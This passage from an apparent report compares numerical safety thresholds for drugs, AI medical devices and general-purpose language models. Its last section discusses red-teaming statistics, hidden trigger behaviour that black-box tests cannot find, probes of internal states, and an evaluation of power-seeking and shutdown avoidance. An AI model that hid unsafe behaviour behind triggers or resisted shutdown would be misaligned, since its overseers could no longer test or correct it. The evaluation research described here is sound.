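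The FDA responded in December 2008 with a limit on the *risk ratio*, which is the rate of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease with the new drug, divided by the rate without it. *Saxagliptin for the treatment of type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes the rule. A company had to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the ratio, and the upper end had to be below 1.8 before approval. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. *Report from the 1st Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit* points out that the rule was formally only a recommendation.

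The size of such a trial depends on the number of heart attacks, strokes and deaths rather than the number of patients. If two equal groups have d of these events in total, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is about 2/√d. The upper end of the interval is then below a ceiling M if

ln(observed ratio) + 1.96 × 2/√d < ln M.

Suppose the drug is harmless, so that the true ratio is 1, and the company wants a 90% chance of passing. The observed ratio will vary by chance, and allowing for this adds 1.28 standard errors. The number of events needed is

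d = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln M)².

This gives 122 events for a ceiling of 1.8 and 611 for a ceiling of 1.3. If 2% of the patients have an event each year, a trial must follow about 10,000 patients for three years to observe 611 events. Companies therefore had a practical reason to recruit people at high risk, and the FDA also recommended it.

The two stages offer very different levels of protection, as these chances of passing show.

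| True risk ratio | Ceiling of 1.8, with 122 events | Ceiling of 1.3, with 611 events |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no added risk) | 90% | 90% |
| 1.2 | 61% | 17% |
| 1.3 | 44% | 2.5% |
| 1.43 (the estimate for rosiglitazone) | 25% | less than 0.1% |

A drug as dangerous as rosiglitazone seemed to be would have had a 1-in-4 chance of passing the first stage. It would almost certainly have failed the second, but only after patients had been taking it for years. The FDA accepted this risk so that companies could sell a drug while they collected the remaining events needed for the second stage.

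A limit on a ratio also allows more harm to people who are already at high risk. A ratio of 1.3 means 6 more events a year for every 1,000 patients if the background rate is 2% a year, but fewer than 1 if it is 0.2%.

### What the diabetes trials found

The rule led to trials that have included more than 160,000 patients since 2008, according to *New Antihyperglycemic Drugs and Heart Failure*.

The SAVOR-TIMI 53 trial of saxagliptin, published in 2013, was among the first to test a drug against this limit. There were 613 events among patients taking saxagliptin and 609 among those taking a placebo. The upper end of the confidence interval was 1.12, so the drug easily met the limit. But 27% more patients on saxagliptin than on placebo were hospitalized for heart failure, which the limit didn't cover. A threshold protects people only from the harms it covers. Doctors learned about this one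 because the trial was large, randomized and recorded more than the rule required.

Some drugs turned out to be good for the heart. In the EMPA-REG OUTCOME trial of 2015, patients taking empagliflozin had 14% fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. A year later, the LEADER trial found a 13% reduction with liraglutide. Both companies were testing for harm, and without the rule they might never have run trials large enough to find these benefits.

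In 2020, the FDA proposed to drop the ceiling. None of the completed trials had found an increase in heart attacks and strokes, so asking every company for another was hard to justify. The case against rosiglitazone had also weakened, and the agency had lifted its restrictions on that drug in 2013 after experts re-examined a large trial. The FDA proposed asking instead for broader safety data, including data from at least 1,500 patients treated for a year, which is 15 times the number in the ICH guideline.

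These results don't prove that the ceiling was unnecessary, since companies may have abandoned risky drugs early because they expected them to fail. But they show that a regulator can set a numerical limit on harm, get companies to test against it, and drop it when the evidence no longer justifies the expense of testing. Companies could test against the limit because the harm was common enough to count. For a side effect that affects 1 in 100,000 people a year, observing 611 events would take about 61 million patient-years.

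### Monitoring after approval

Regulators therefore learn about most rare side effects after a drug is on the market. For decades, they relied mainly on doctors and patients to report suspected cases. Duijnhoven and colleagues explain that this can work for rare conditions, but not for common illnesses that take a long time to develop. Among 200 patients like those in the rosiglitazone trials, a doctor would have expected 0.7 heart attacks without the drug and 1.0 with it, a difference too small for any doctor to notice.

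Newer systems search the health records of many patients for side effects that occur more often than expected. The FDA has one called Sentinel, and the European Union has funded a similar project. Since 2005, European law has provided for *risk management plans*, which describe what is still unknown about a new drug and how the company will find out. Regulators can then change the label, restrict who may take the drug, or withdraw it.

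By November 2011, six of the 200 medicines in the European study had been suspended or withdrawn. The median number of people tested was higher for these six than for the others (2,161 compared with 1,694), though with so few medicines the difference could easily be due to chance.

Monitoring works only if someone collects and publishes the results. American law requires companies to post trial results within a year of completion, but Narayan and colleagues report that the average delay was more than three years for trials of drugs approved in 2020. By 2021, the FDA had sent four notices of noncompliance and collected no fines. Prasad and Makary linked their one-trial policy to a new effort to collect data on all drugs and devices after approval, but Califf complained that their article gave no details. A regulator that asks for less evidence before approval depends more on data collected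 afterward.

An AI regulator who adopted the safety standards for drugs would accept much weaker evidence than a limit of 1 dangerous failure in 10,000 uses requires. Drug regulators can justify accepting such evidence because controlled trials also measure a drug's benefit, so regulators can weigh the remaining risk against it. A developer who has tested only an AI system's failure rate has not measured its benefit.

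A drug stays the same, unlike Waymo's software, so each year of use adds evidence about the same product. Prescriptions show who took a drug and when, but there may be no record linking a chatbot's advice to the harm it caused. An AI model can be easier to withdraw than a drug, since a company can switch off a model on its own servers within minutes. However, nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

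## Clinical studies of medical AI devices

The FDA also regulates medical devices, including software that reads scans or warns doctors about patients at risk. By September 2026, its public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

The legal standard for devices is "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, which is more flexible than the standard for drugs. Under the FDA's rules, a device is safe if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks, and effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is meant for. The rules set no maximum failure rate, and companies can support claims of safety and effectiveness with anything from controlled trials to well-documented case histories.

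### Three routes to the market

The evidence a company needs depends on its route. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, describe three:

- **Premarket approval** is the strictest route and is mainly for devices that could cause serious injury or illness. The company has to show that its own device is safe and effective, usually with clinical data.
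- **De Novo** is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. The company again needs evidence about its own device, and the FDA then writes rules for later devices of the same type.
- **510(k)** is for a device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called its *predicate*. It doesn't always require a clinical study.

Almost all AI devices take the 510(k) route. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed 903 devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* and found that 877 had used 510(k), 22 De Novo and 2 premarket approval.

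Lin and colleagues warn that small added risks can build up from one generation of devices to the next. Suppose each new device's sensitivity is 2 percentage points lower than its predicate's, a difference too small for most studies to detect. After five generations, sensitivity would be 10 points lower. About a third of the AI devices on this route descend from devices without AI. Windecker and colleagues note that even a voluntarily recalled device can serve as a predicate.

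### The trial of an eye-screening system

The closest thing to a statistical threshold for medical AI comes from the De Novo application for IDx-DR. This system examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In April 2018, it became the first AI system the FDA authorized to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the image.

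The FDA's summary of the case, republished in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, gives "performance thresholds" of 85% for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the system detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of people without it whom the system clears).

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR at ten primary care clinics. The company that makes it paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and kept the results from the company until the data were final. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures, and three specialist readers decided by majority vote which patients had more than mild disease.

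The trial enrolled 900 people, and the researchers could fully analyze 819. IDx-DR detected the disease in 173 of the 198 people who had it and correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the 621 who did not. The table gives the official results, which come from a statistical model and differ slightly from these raw counts.

| | Null hypothesis | FDA "threshold" | Result | 95% confidence interval |
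|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% or lower | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% or lower | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the trial did not show that IDx-DR meets that figure. It only needed to show a sensitivity above 75%, the figure in the null hypothesis. The 85% was the *alternative hypothesis*, a sensitivity at which the system should have a good chance of passing.

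IDx-DR detected 173 of 198 cases, which is much stronger evidence for a sensitivity above 75% than for one above 85%. A system with a true sensitivity of 75% would detect at least that many in about one trial in 80,000, while a system at 85% would do so in about one in five. To rule out 85% by the same standard, IDx-DR would have had to detect at least 179 cases, or 90.4%. The specificity result is stronger, since its whole confidence interval lies above 82.5%.

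The gap between the two hypotheses largely determines the size of the trial. If p₀ is the sensitivity to rule out and p₁ is the true sensitivity, the number of people with the disease has to be about

n = ((1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.04√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false approval to 2.5%, and the 1.04 gives the system an 85% chance of passing. With p₀ = 75% and p₁ = 85%, the required number of people with the disease is 149, which matches the trial's plan. To rule out a sensitivity of 85% or less, the trial would have needed about 1,900 people with the disease and about 7,800 participants in all, assuming the true sensitivity was the observed 87.4%.

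Abràmoff and colleagues write that the 85% and 82.5% reflected "anticipated enrollment numbers" as well as regulatory requirements, so the expected size of the trial helped determine the standard. They don't explain why 75% was low enough to be the null hypothesis, but they cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients' eyes detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases.

### What the trial left uncertain

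The main result excludes 33 people for whom IDx-DR could not get a usable picture, ten of whom had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would reduce the observed sensitivity to 83.2%. This count is harsh, because users are instructed to retest or refer anyone without a result. The main result also excludes 40 people who had no complete expert grading. If IDx-DR was wrong about all of them, its sensitivity was 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%, just above the null value.

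The participants in the IDx-DR study were not a random sample of patients, because partway through, the researchers began looking for people with high blood sugar to find enough cases of retinopathy. They corrected the specificity for this but planned no correction for sensitivity. IDx-DR detected every patient with the more advanced stages of retinopathy, so including more of these patients could make its sensitivity look higher than it would be in an ordinary clinic.

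IDx-DR missed the disease in 25 of 819 people, or about 3% of uses. That is 300 times the limit of 1 dangerous failure in 10,000 uses. The FDA still concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. Fewer than half of people with diabetes get the recommended eye exams, so for many patients the realistic alternative was no exam.

The agency also reasoned that the disease progresses slowly and that later screenings could catch what an earlier one missed. This works only if the device does not keep missing the same patients. In a smaller study, 24 people each had ten sets of pictures taken, and for 23 of them IDx-DR gave the same result every time. Repeating the test the next day would therefore help very little, but a screening a year later could help because the disease may have become easier to see.

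The FDA's rules for later devices of this type require studies of sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals. They also forbid treating several samples from one patient as independent without good reason. They set no minimum for either measure, so the 85% used in one trial did not become a general threshold.

### How much evidence most devices have

Few AI devices have had a trial like this. Of the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues reviewed, 505 had a reported clinical study, 218 had an explicit statement that there was none, and the other 180 had no information either way in their public documents. Only 53 of the studies were clearly *prospective*, meaning that the researchers planned them before collecting the data, and 12 of those were randomized. About half of the reports omitted the study design, so the true number of prospective studies is probably higher.

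Most studies are also small. Lin and colleagues reviewed 691 devices and found that, among the studies that reported their size, the median had 300 participants. If 75 of the 300 participants had the disease and the device detected 65 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 77% to 93%.

Fewer than one device in five reported the number of sites, and the median among those that did was four. Adding patients at the same four hospitals doesn't show how well a device will work at a fifth. If a device works well at four randomly chosen hospitals, then by the calculation for a clean record, it could still work badly at up to 53% of all hospitals. Good results at ten sites, the number in the IDx-DR trial, would lower that limit to 26%, and good results at 59 would lower it to 5%.

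Even fewer studies test whether patients end up healthier. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 devices to registered trials. Only three of these had trials that mainly measured outcomes of direct importance to patients, such as survival. The search would miss trials that companies did not register or mention in their FDA summaries. Accuracy is also reasonable to measure for a device that only detects disease, if doctors already know that early treatment helps, as they do for diabetic retinopathy.

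Recalls provide some evidence of how devices perform after clearance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found recalls for 60 of 950 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, and devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports recalls for 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. This does not show that clinical studies prevent recalls, because the devices also differ in other ways. For example, products combining software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. After adjusting for this and other differences, the paper estimates that a typical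 radiology device has a 4.9% chance of a recall within a year if it has no clinical study and 3.7% if it has one. The uncertainty around both estimates is much larger than the difference between them.

Recalls are a poor measure of an AI model's errors. The causes of recalls that Lin and colleagues list include a probe handle that could crack and grease that left marks on scans. A model that misses 20% of tumors may never be recalled, because nobody compares its answers with the correct diagnoses.

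### Results in new hospitals

The best-known example of distribution shift in medicine is a model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. The model warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported that it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital and found a rate of 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and gave alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. More than half of American hospitals had installed it. The FDA had not reviewed the model, so the case shows what can happen without independent testing, not that the agency's review failed.

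IDx-DR also did worse outside the laboratory. An almost identical version detected 97% of cases in an existing collection of images, compared with 87% in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the photographers were less experienced and the patients were chosen less selectively. But the standard for judging the software also changed, because the experts saw the same pictures as the software in the laboratory and more than twice as much of the retina in the trial.

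The definition of the disease can matter even more than the setting. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a test of IDx-DR on patients in a Dutch diabetes program. The software's sensitivity was 91% under one grading system and 68% under another. If a regulator required a sensitivity of at least 75%, the software would pass under the first grading system and fail under the second, with the same patients.

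Distribution shift can improve one measure of a device's performance while worsening another. Suppose IDx-DR keeps its sensitivity and specificity but moves to a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, instead of about 24% as in the trial. The share of its referrals that are correct falls from 75% to 33%, but the share of cleared patients who have the disease also falls, from 4.3% to 0.7%. A regulator could see this as an improvement or a deterioration, depending on which error the threshold limits.

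Some post-deployment studies have encouraging results. The same review describes a Spanish study of more than 42,000 patients that compared general practitioners' eye screening before and after they started using a different AI system. They detected more disease with its help, and their specificity remained high. This kind of comparison measures what the software adds, although other changes over the same period may have contributed to the results.

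In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, according to Mondaq. Medical Device Network reports that the agency believes the retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks many devices rely on are not designed to predict behavior in changing conditions.

### Updating an authorized device

Old results may not apply to a new version of the software, just as they may not apply to a new hospital. In its IDx-DR application, the company had to specify how large a change would require a new 510(k) application. A later version went through 510(k), but its application relied on the original trial because the changes did not affect clinical performance, according to Innolitics.

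A *predetermined change control plan* lets a company get changes approved in advance. The company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what result is good enough. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release updates that follow it without a new application. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the first plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorized them.

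The FDA finalized guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024. In January 2025, it published draft guidance covering the whole life of an AI-enabled device. In the draft, the FDA asks companies to report results by patient subgroup, with measures of uncertainty. Neither document sets a general sample size or minimum accuracy. The company proposes the criteria and the FDA decides whether to accept them.

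An update often needs fewer patients than the original trial, because both versions can read the same images. Suppose a plan allows a new version only if its sensitivity is less than 5 percentage points below that of the authorized version. If the two are equally good and disagree about 6% of people with the disease, the number of such people needed is about

n = (1.96 + 1.04)² × 0.06 / 0.05² = 216.

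Testing each version on different patients would require about 790 people with the disease per version. Testing the versions on the same patients requires fewer people because the versions tend to agree, so the reduction would be smaller for a complete redesign than for a small adjustment.

An updated version should always be compared with the version that went through the original trial. Otherwise successive updates could each lose a few points of performance, and the losses could add up, as they can across a chain of predicate devices. Frequent updates also raise the problems of testing many versions and reusing a test set.

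### Devices built on language models

IDx-DR has only a few possible outputs for a retinal photograph, and experts can say which is correct. A chatbot that discusses symptoms can receive almost any message and give almost any reply. According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA has acknowledged that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit such devices.

So far, one way to get clearance has been to limit what the language model does. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that works under a clinician's supervision, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Its language model handles the conversation, which supplies information to a fixed protocol. The Medical Futurist wrote in September 2026 that no authorized device used a language model, but it apparently overlooked this one. The design makes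 testing easier because engineers can check the protocol like ordinary software and concentrate on whether the conversation gives it the right information.

The FDA also has a pilot program, TEMPO, that exempts some digital health products from premarket authorization while their makers collect data from real use. MedTech Dive reports that one participant offers cognitive behavioral therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent.

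In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. The agency's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not guidance and does not set expectations for evidence. The paper has drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The paper suggests evaluating these devices somewhat like doctors, who qualify without being examined on every possible case. A device would first undergo benchmark tests. Innolitics lists ten areas to test, including recognizing emergencies, resisting attempts to push the device outside its role, and giving consistent answers to reworded questions. Excessive caution would also count as a failure, since sending everyone to the emergency room does harm. The tests would cover the finished product, not just the language model inside it.

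The comparison with doctors has limits. A medical exam is informative partly because examiners have long experience of how people who pass it go on to perform. Much less is known about how language models perform after passing such exams, and a model may have seen a public benchmark's questions during training.

Because benchmark scores may not show how a device performs with real patients, the FDA proposes a second stage, "clinical confirmation", with methods that range from tests on past cases to prospective trials. In one of these, *shadow deployment*, nobody acts on the device's output, as in EASA's shadow operations. This works well for a system that summarizes records but less well for a chatbot, because a patient who never sees the chatbot's first answer can't reply to it. Actors playing patients can hold a full conversation with the chatbot, but someone has to decide which patients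 they will play.

The agency has not decided what score is high enough or how many cases a study should include, and it asked for advice on sample sizes. For questions with no single right answer, one suggestion is to compare the device with "a median clinician in practice". That would be a relative threshold, like the ceiling on heart risk for diabetes drugs, and its strictness would depend on how well ordinary clinicians perform.

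The most important question may be whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" (quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026) in exchange for more monitoring after sale. Innolitics, which helps companies get FDA clearance, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before sale tests one version at one moment and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring keeps producing evidence about the product people use.

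That argument is convincing for common errors. If independent clinicians review 300 random conversations a month, they have a 95% chance each month of seeing an error that occurs in 1 of 100 conversations. But they have only a 3% chance of seeing one that occurs in 1 of 10,000, even though a device with 100,000 conversations a month would make that error about ten times between reviews.

Monitoring must also cover changes the manufacturer did not choose. Many of these products run on another company's language model, which that company may update at any time. Covington reports that the FDA has asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts and technical controls. Without such safeguards, a manufacturer could have sound clinical evidence for a version patients no longer use.

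## Safety tests of general-purpose models

The company that sells a general-purpose model can't describe the operating distribution in advance, because users decide what to type, whereas a hospital decides which scans its diagnostic software will read. Some users also want help doing harm. When the model refuses, they reword the request and try again, so each new input depends on the model's last answer.

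The way a model is used also changes after release, as people discover what it is good at, other companies build products on it, and methods for getting around its safeguards spread. Suppose a model fails dangerously on 1 in a million ordinary requests and on 1 in 50 attacks. If 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, the overall failure rate is about 1 in 330,000, well within a limit of 1 in 10,000. If attacks rise to 1 request in 100, the rate is about 1 in 5,000, twice the limit, even though the model is the same.

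Testers usually rely on collections of harmful prompts, which look quite different from ordinary requests. Kaur compared two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On average, two test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as a test prompt was to a real request. The test prompts may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but this is hard to check because there is no large public collection of real attacks.

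### Carrying a test result over to real use

In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a theorem about models that learn from one distribution and work in another. Their *domain-adaptation bound* covers models that give yes-or-no answers, such as whether to refuse a request:

error in use ≤ error in tests + distance between the distributions + λ.

In symbols, with Q for the test distribution, P for the operating distribution and h for the model,

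R_P(h) ≤ R_Q(h) + ½ d_HΔH(Q, P) + λ.

H is the class of models that h belongs to. The distance term, ½ d_HΔH, is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree on test inputs and how often they disagree on real ones. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of test error and error in use that any single model in H could achieve. It is large if the same words call for different answers in the two settings. For example, a request for help getting into an email account may come from the owner in most tests and from a thief in many real cases.

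Before release, a developer can estimate only the error in tests. Estimating the distance requires a sample of real inputs, which a new product doesn't have, although a small trial release or the records of an older model may provide a rough substitute. Estimating λ requires real inputs and their correct answers, and a developer who had those could measure the model's error in use directly, without the theorem.

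The distance also has to be tiny to be useful to a regulator. If two models in the class disagree on 0.1% of test prompts and 1.1% of real requests, the distance is at least 1 percentage point. Even if the model made no mistakes in testing, that is 100 times a limit of 1 in 10,000.

For a finished model and a fixed definition of harm, there is a simpler version without λ:

failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in tests + V.

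V is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. Suppose someone flips a coin to choose between a random test prompt and a random real request. A program that guesses which one was chosen can be right at most (1 + V)/2 of the time. If a program is right 75% of the time, V is at least 0.5, and the bound allows a failure rate of at least 50% in use.

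A model can be safe even when V is large, because the prompts may differ only in ways that don't affect safety. But somebody has to show that the differences are harmless, and that requires evidence beyond the test results.

### What a clean benchmark is worth

Even if test prompts resembled real requests, a test would need enough of them. Kaur measures the value of a result by its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the model has a high failure rate, divided by its probability if the rate is half as high. A result with a ratio of 1 is not evidence for either failure rate.

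AdvBench has 520 prompts. For a model that gives no harmful answer to any of them, the ratio for 1 failure in 1,000 against 1 in 2,000 is

(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77.

Someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44% chance. The table also includes the ratio for a single harmful answer.

| Failure rates compared | No harmful answer in 520 | One harmful answer in 520 |
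|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 against 1 in 200 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 2,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 against 1 in 20,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |

For harms near 1 in 100, a clean result is good evidence because it cuts the odds of the higher rate about 14-fold. Even a result with one harmful answer favors the lower rate, because a model that fails once in 100 uses would usually give about five. For harms near 1 in 10,000, a clean result barely changes the odds, while one harmful answer nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. Kaur uses this to argue against both people who dismiss safety benchmarks and people who cite them as evidence about rare catastrophes.

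With 100,000 prompts, a clean result at least halves the odds of the higher rate only if that rate is above about 1 in 72,000. Kaur assumes that a tester could feasibly run at most 100,000. Automated testing may raise that ceiling, but ten times as many prompts would lower the 1-in-72,000 limit only to about 1 in 720,000, and those prompts would also have to be nearly independent.

Actual benchmarks are far smaller. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Kaur also reviewed nine public documents about leading AI models and found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and cases.

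### Skilled attackers

Expert testers can get more evidence from fewer attempts by trying to break the model's safeguards, which AI companies call *red-teaming*. Kaur's calculation covers this too. Let q₁ be the chance that a team of attackers succeeds against a dangerous model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If n independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is

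((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))^n.

If attackers break 90% of unacceptable models (q₁) and 10% of acceptable ones (q₀), a single failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is unacceptable to one-ninth. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But if the attackers also break 85% of acceptable models, one failed campaign reduces the odds by only a third. The attack success rate, the usual measure of red-teaming, does not include a comparison between acceptable and unacceptable models.

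If an expert sends a model 100 messages, each based on the last reply, the whole campaign counts as one independent trial, not 100.

To measure q₁, testers need a *positive control*, a model they know to be dangerous in the relevant way, and they have to check how often their methods expose the danger. Kaur reports that AI companies often build such models but almost never publish the resulting rate. Without that rate, nobody can tell whether a campaign failed because the model is safe or because the attackers were weak.

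A failed attack campaign also can't show that a product meets a limit on failures per use. The failure rate depends on how many users attack the model and how skilled they are, so the problem of the operating distribution also arises here.

### Behavior that tests rarely trigger

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong a tester can be who sees only a model's inputs and outputs. Suppose a model behaves safely except when a request has some particular feature, such as being in a certain dialect. The feature appears in a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of real ones. L is the difference between the model's failure rates with and without the feature, and m is the number of tests. For any method of estimating the failure rate in use, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

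(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose the feature appears in 1 of 100,000 test inputs and 1 of 10 real requests, and the model always fails when it appears. Then ε = 10^−5, δ = 0.1 and L = 1. With 10,000 tests, the expected error is at least 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023, which is more than 200 times a limit of 1 in 10,000.

The proof compares this model with one that never fails. There is a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 tests contains the feature, in which case the two models give identical results. The tester then has to report the same estimate for both, although their failure rates in use are 10% and zero. The best compromise is to report about 4.8% when no test fails, which gives an average error of about 4.8 percentage points for either model. The formula gives a lower figure because the proof is not as tight as it could be.

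This result is a worst case over possible models, and Srivastava acknowledges that it does not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. The problem can also arise when the model is not deceptive. One of Srivastava's examples is a driverless car whose developers rarely tested it in snow, sold to someone who lives where it snows all winter.

If testers think of the feature, they can easily add more snow or more of the dialect. If they don't, they need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of including it at least once. They also can't know that they need 300,000, because that number depends on ε, which they don't know.

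Testers may do better by choosing inputs in response to earlier results. Srivastava proves a limit for these testers too, (εL/4)(1 − mε), but with the same ε, L and m it is only about 2 in a million. It is this small because the models in the proof have triggers that are, on average, no more common in use than in testing. A second, more worrying result is that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model could contain unsafe behavior that no tester with realistic computing power could find from its inputs and outputs alone.

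### Looking inside the model

Testers with access to a model's internals don't have to wait for a dangerous output. They can train a *probe*, a small program that reads the model's internal activity and tries to detect a particular state, such as the one that leads to unsafe behavior. The probe will make mistakes, but the testers can correct for them if they know its sensitivity and specificity:

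share of inputs with the state = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If both are 95% and the probe flags 14% of real requests, the state occurs in (0.14 − 0.05)/0.9, or 10%, of them.

Testers still need real requests to apply the formula, so access to the model's internals does not solve the problem of an unknown operating distribution. They also need known examples of the state to measure the probe's sensitivity, and they have none for a danger nobody has thought of.

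Small mistakes in the correction matter a great deal when the state is rare. If the state occurs in 1 of 10,000 requests, the same probe flags 5.009% of them, and nearly all of those are false alarms. If the probe's true specificity were 94.99% instead of 95%, the error in the corrected estimate would be slightly larger than the rate the testers are trying to measure. Such a probe can expose a common hidden problem but can't establish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

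Srivastava also combines the probe with measurements of harm to estimate the overall failure rate, but the formula for this is wrong. Suppose that, in the example with 14% flagged, every request that triggers the state ends in harm and no other request does. The true failure rate is 10%, but the formula would give about 4.3%, however much data the testers collected.

### Forecasting rare failures

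A model that handles a billion requests a day and fails on 1 in 10,000 of them fails 100,000 times a day. For the most harmful outputs, developers want to know whether *any* request will produce one, even if none did in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues try to predict this from a test with far fewer requests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

A model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses once may get a harmful answer on another try. The method gets more information from each prompt by estimating its *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behavior. Two prompts that the model refused can have very different elicitation probabilities, such as 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion.

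The researchers then look at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the level that only 1 prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k),

and estimate the constants c and k from the ten highest values in the test.

Suppose 1 prompt in 100 has at least a 1-in-a-million chance of eliciting a harmful answer, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 1-in-10,000 chance. The negative natural logarithm of the probability has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third each time the prompts become ten times rarer, 1 prompt in 10,000 will have a chance of at least about 1 in 460, and 1 in 100,000 will have a chance of at least about 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably produce no harmful answer, but a developer could still use the probabilities measured in it to predict the risk.

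The main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts asking how to make it. The researchers measured how likely several Claude models were to respond with one particular harmful answer. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual values.

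When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to make forecasts for 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings, 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method. They also forecast how often a prompt would exceed a given elicitation probability when none of the test prompts had done so. With 1,000 prompts, these forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 6, compared with about 10,000 for the simpler method.

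The researchers also tested a model for power-seeking and attempts to avoid shutdown. They gave it up to 100,000 assistant roles, asked it multiple-choice questions, and forecast the highest probability of a bad choice in any role. The average error was 5 percentage points, or 14 if no role in the test had pushed the probability above 50%. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does in real work.

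The forecasts assume that the pattern among the ten highest values continues far beyond the test. The experiments support this for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test, but a product with billions of requests would need a longer extrapolation. The forecasts also assume that test prompts and real requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model or users who find new uses for it.

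The method also gives no confidence level. If its forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of 6, a forecast of 1 in 60,000 is weak support for a limit of 1 in 10,000. For now, it is most useful as a warning, since a developer who sees the highest probabilities rising has a reason to fix the model or delay its release.

### A trial with 153 novices

A dangerous answer harms people only if someone can use it. Developers often infer whether people can use a model's answers from written biology tests, in which leading models outperform experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tests the assumption that a model with high scores can help beginners in a real laboratory.

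The trial had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience. A computer randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading AI models, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The AI companies' safety classifiers were off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

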